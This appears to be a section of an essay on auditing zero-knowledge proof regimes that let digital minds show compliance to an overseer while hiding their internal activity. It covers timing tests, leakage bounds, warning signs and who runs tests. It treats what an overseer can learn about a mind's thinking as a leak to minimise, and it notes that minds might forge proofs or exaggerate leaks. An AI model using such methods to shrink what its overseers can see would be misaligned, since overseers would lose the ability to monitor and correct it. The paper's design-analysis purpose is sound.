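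Suppose the classifier is right in exactly 5,000 of 10,000 trials, as expected from guessing. The upper 95% confidence limit on its true accuracy is still 50.8%. If its accuracy were that high, and the mind did the same activity in every interval, an overseer could identify the activity at five standard errors after about 92,000 intervals, or 21 months.

In general, a test that finds no sign of a leak can still miss one that an overseer could detect in a record about nine times as long. Covering ten years would take roughly 57,000 trials, and the full-size proofs for those trials would take more than 750 years on a single GPU. Using shorter traces would reduce the work, but testers would miss any fault that appeared only in long ones.

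Some leaks appear only after many proofs. Solberg warns that Sable would give away a company's secret weights after about 20,000 proofs, because each one reveals a little about them. At one proof per interval, the example mind would reach that number in 139 days. A tester who examined only a few hundred proofs might see nothing wrong. The testers should therefore also give the classifier long simulated records and let it use averages, daily rhythms and comparisons with public events, as a real overseer would.

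### Timing tests and estimates in bits

To judge whether the prover takes different times on empty and busy traces of equal length, testers can use Welch's t-test, a standard way to compare two averages. It divides the difference by its standard error:

$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1-\bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}.$$

Here $\bar{x}$ is the average time, $s$ is the standard deviation and $n$ is the number of runs of each kind. Zellic's measurements of Penumbra, with 100 runs of each kind, give a $t$ between 6 and 11, so the 2% difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. Finding a difference a tenth as large with the same confidence would take 10,000 runs of each kind.

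The testers should mix the two kinds of run in random order. Otherwise, a processor that slowed down as it warmed up could create a false difference or hide a real one. They should also compare the slowest runs, since two provers with the same average time can differ in how often they are very late. They have to repeat the test on the compiled program after every update.

Wang's results show why testing one component is not enough. Part of each layer always takes about 6.3 seconds to prove, because the proof reserves the same amount of space for models of different widths, but the attention part takes from 0.9 to 184 seconds, depending on the width. Wang explicitly excludes side channels, so NanoZK's proof of zero knowledge does not cover this timing difference.

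An estimate in bits is harder to get right than a comparison of averages. The usual method counts how often each activity produces each observation and calculates the information they share. With small samples, random variation makes this estimate too high. For ten activities, ten possible observations and 1,000 trials, the estimate averages about 0.058 bits even when there is no leak. Over ten years of intervals, that error would add up to more than 30,000 bits. The testers can correct for this by shuffling the labels many times and recalculating the estimate each time. If the real estimate is no higher than most of the shuffled ones, they have found no evidence of a leak, though they should still report an upper confidence limit.

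The choice of measure also matters. Tizpaz-Niari and colleagues calculated three measures for their small program with 1,023 possible secrets. With the doubling defence, an attacker still lacked 9.0 of the original 10 bits on average and needed about 321 guesses to find the secret. But for the ten secrets that were easiest to recognise, the attacker needed an average of only 5.5 guesses. A reviewer who saw only the first two measures might approve a design that failed completely for a few minds.

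If a failure never occurs in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about $3/n$. A daily batch that never overflowed in 1,000 test days could still overflow about 11 times in ten years.

Song aims for an honest provider to fail at most once in about a million replies, because a failure that depends on the hidden computation reveals something about it. Showing this through testing alone would take about three million proofs without a failure, or 60 years of the example mind's intervals. Song tested 1.85 million blocks of computation without a false rejection, but each proof checks hundreds of samples, so the failure rate could still be far above the target. Song therefore relies mainly on a mathematical argument and uses the tests to check that real hardware meets the argument's assumptions.

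### Why a counted bound is stronger than a failed attack

When an attack fails, the testers learn only that one classifier, with one set of training data, could not find a leak. The leakage bound limits every classifier, including those that nobody has invented, and the proof is short. Suppose the overseer wants to guess a secret $s$ after seeing one of $N$ possible records $o$. Its best strategy is to name the most likely secret for each record, so its chance of being right is

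$$\sum_o \max_s P(s)\,P(o\mid s) \;\le\; \sum_o \max_s P(s) \;=\; N\max_s P(s).$$

The inequality holds because no probability $P(o\mid s)$ can exceed 1. The last term is $N$ times the overseer's chance of guessing correctly without any record. The argument does not depend on how clever the overseer is or how much computing power it has.

The design's weak point is the count of possible records. If the designer forgot that the overseer could see arrival times to the second, the true $N$ is much larger than the one in the formula. If the count is one but an attack's classifier is still right 53% of the time over 10,000 trials, the designer has left something off the list. A reviewer should therefore ask for the count first and use the attacks to look for mistakes in it.

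### Warning signs

Some faults are visible before anyone runs a test. A reviewer should ask for an explanation of any of the following:

- Proof sizes that vary. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) used a virtual machine to prove that compiled code matched its source, and its proofs ranged from 0.26 to 114 megabytes across 200 random programs.
- Settings that the mind or its software chooses separately for each run, even if the purpose is only to save memory.
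- Extra proofs, late proofs or changes of schedule when a trace exceeds the limit.
- A prover that runs out of memory on long traces. Xia and colleagues found that one fine-tuning job failed on a GPU with 40 gigabytes but finished on one with 80. The reviewer should ask for a test at the maximum length on the hardware that the mind will actually use.
- Renewals that depend on use. FlashProve's commitment to a model's weights covers about 16 million requests. If a mind renewed such a commitment only when it ran out, the date would show how much it had been thinking, so renewals should follow a public calendar.
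- A security argument that leaves timing out of scope, with no other document that deals with it.

None of these proves that a scheme leaks anything important, but each lets something secret affect what the overseer sees. The designer should be able to say how many bits each one could carry.

### Who should run the tests

The overseer has the records, the money and probably the best classifiers, but it gains from any leak it finds and keeps quiet about. A mind has a strong incentive to look for leaks, but it might exaggerate them to get more padding, or object to a useful rule on the grounds that proving compliance reveals too much.

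One solution is to let each side look for the faults that would hurt it. Representatives of the minds would commission the tests for leaks, and the overseer would commission tests of whether a mind could forge a proof. Both would have to publish their attacks as software that anyone could run on artificial traces, so that others could check whether a claimed leak was exaggerated. An independent body could settle disputes and pay both teams from the same public budget, because otherwise the overseer could outspend the minds.

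This would not stop the overseer from developing better attacks in secret. A law could require it to disclose them, but minds would have trouble checking whether it did. The counted bound still protects them, because it does not depend on what the overseer knows.

Independent reviewers would also need to read the code. FlashProve is unusually open to review, with a public prover and two separate programs for checking its proofs. Its developers used Lean, a tool for checking mathematical arguments by computer, to prove that the protocol is sound and zero-knowledge. But according to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, and nobody has formally verified the prover.

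For a digital mind, that gap would be in the worst place, because the mind's privacy depends on the prover. The prover handles the mind's thoughts in readable form and determines how long each proof takes. The programs that check proofs protect the overseer from a dishonest mind, and one of FlashProve's already has a machine-checked guarantee. If a regime can verify only one more component, it should be the prover.
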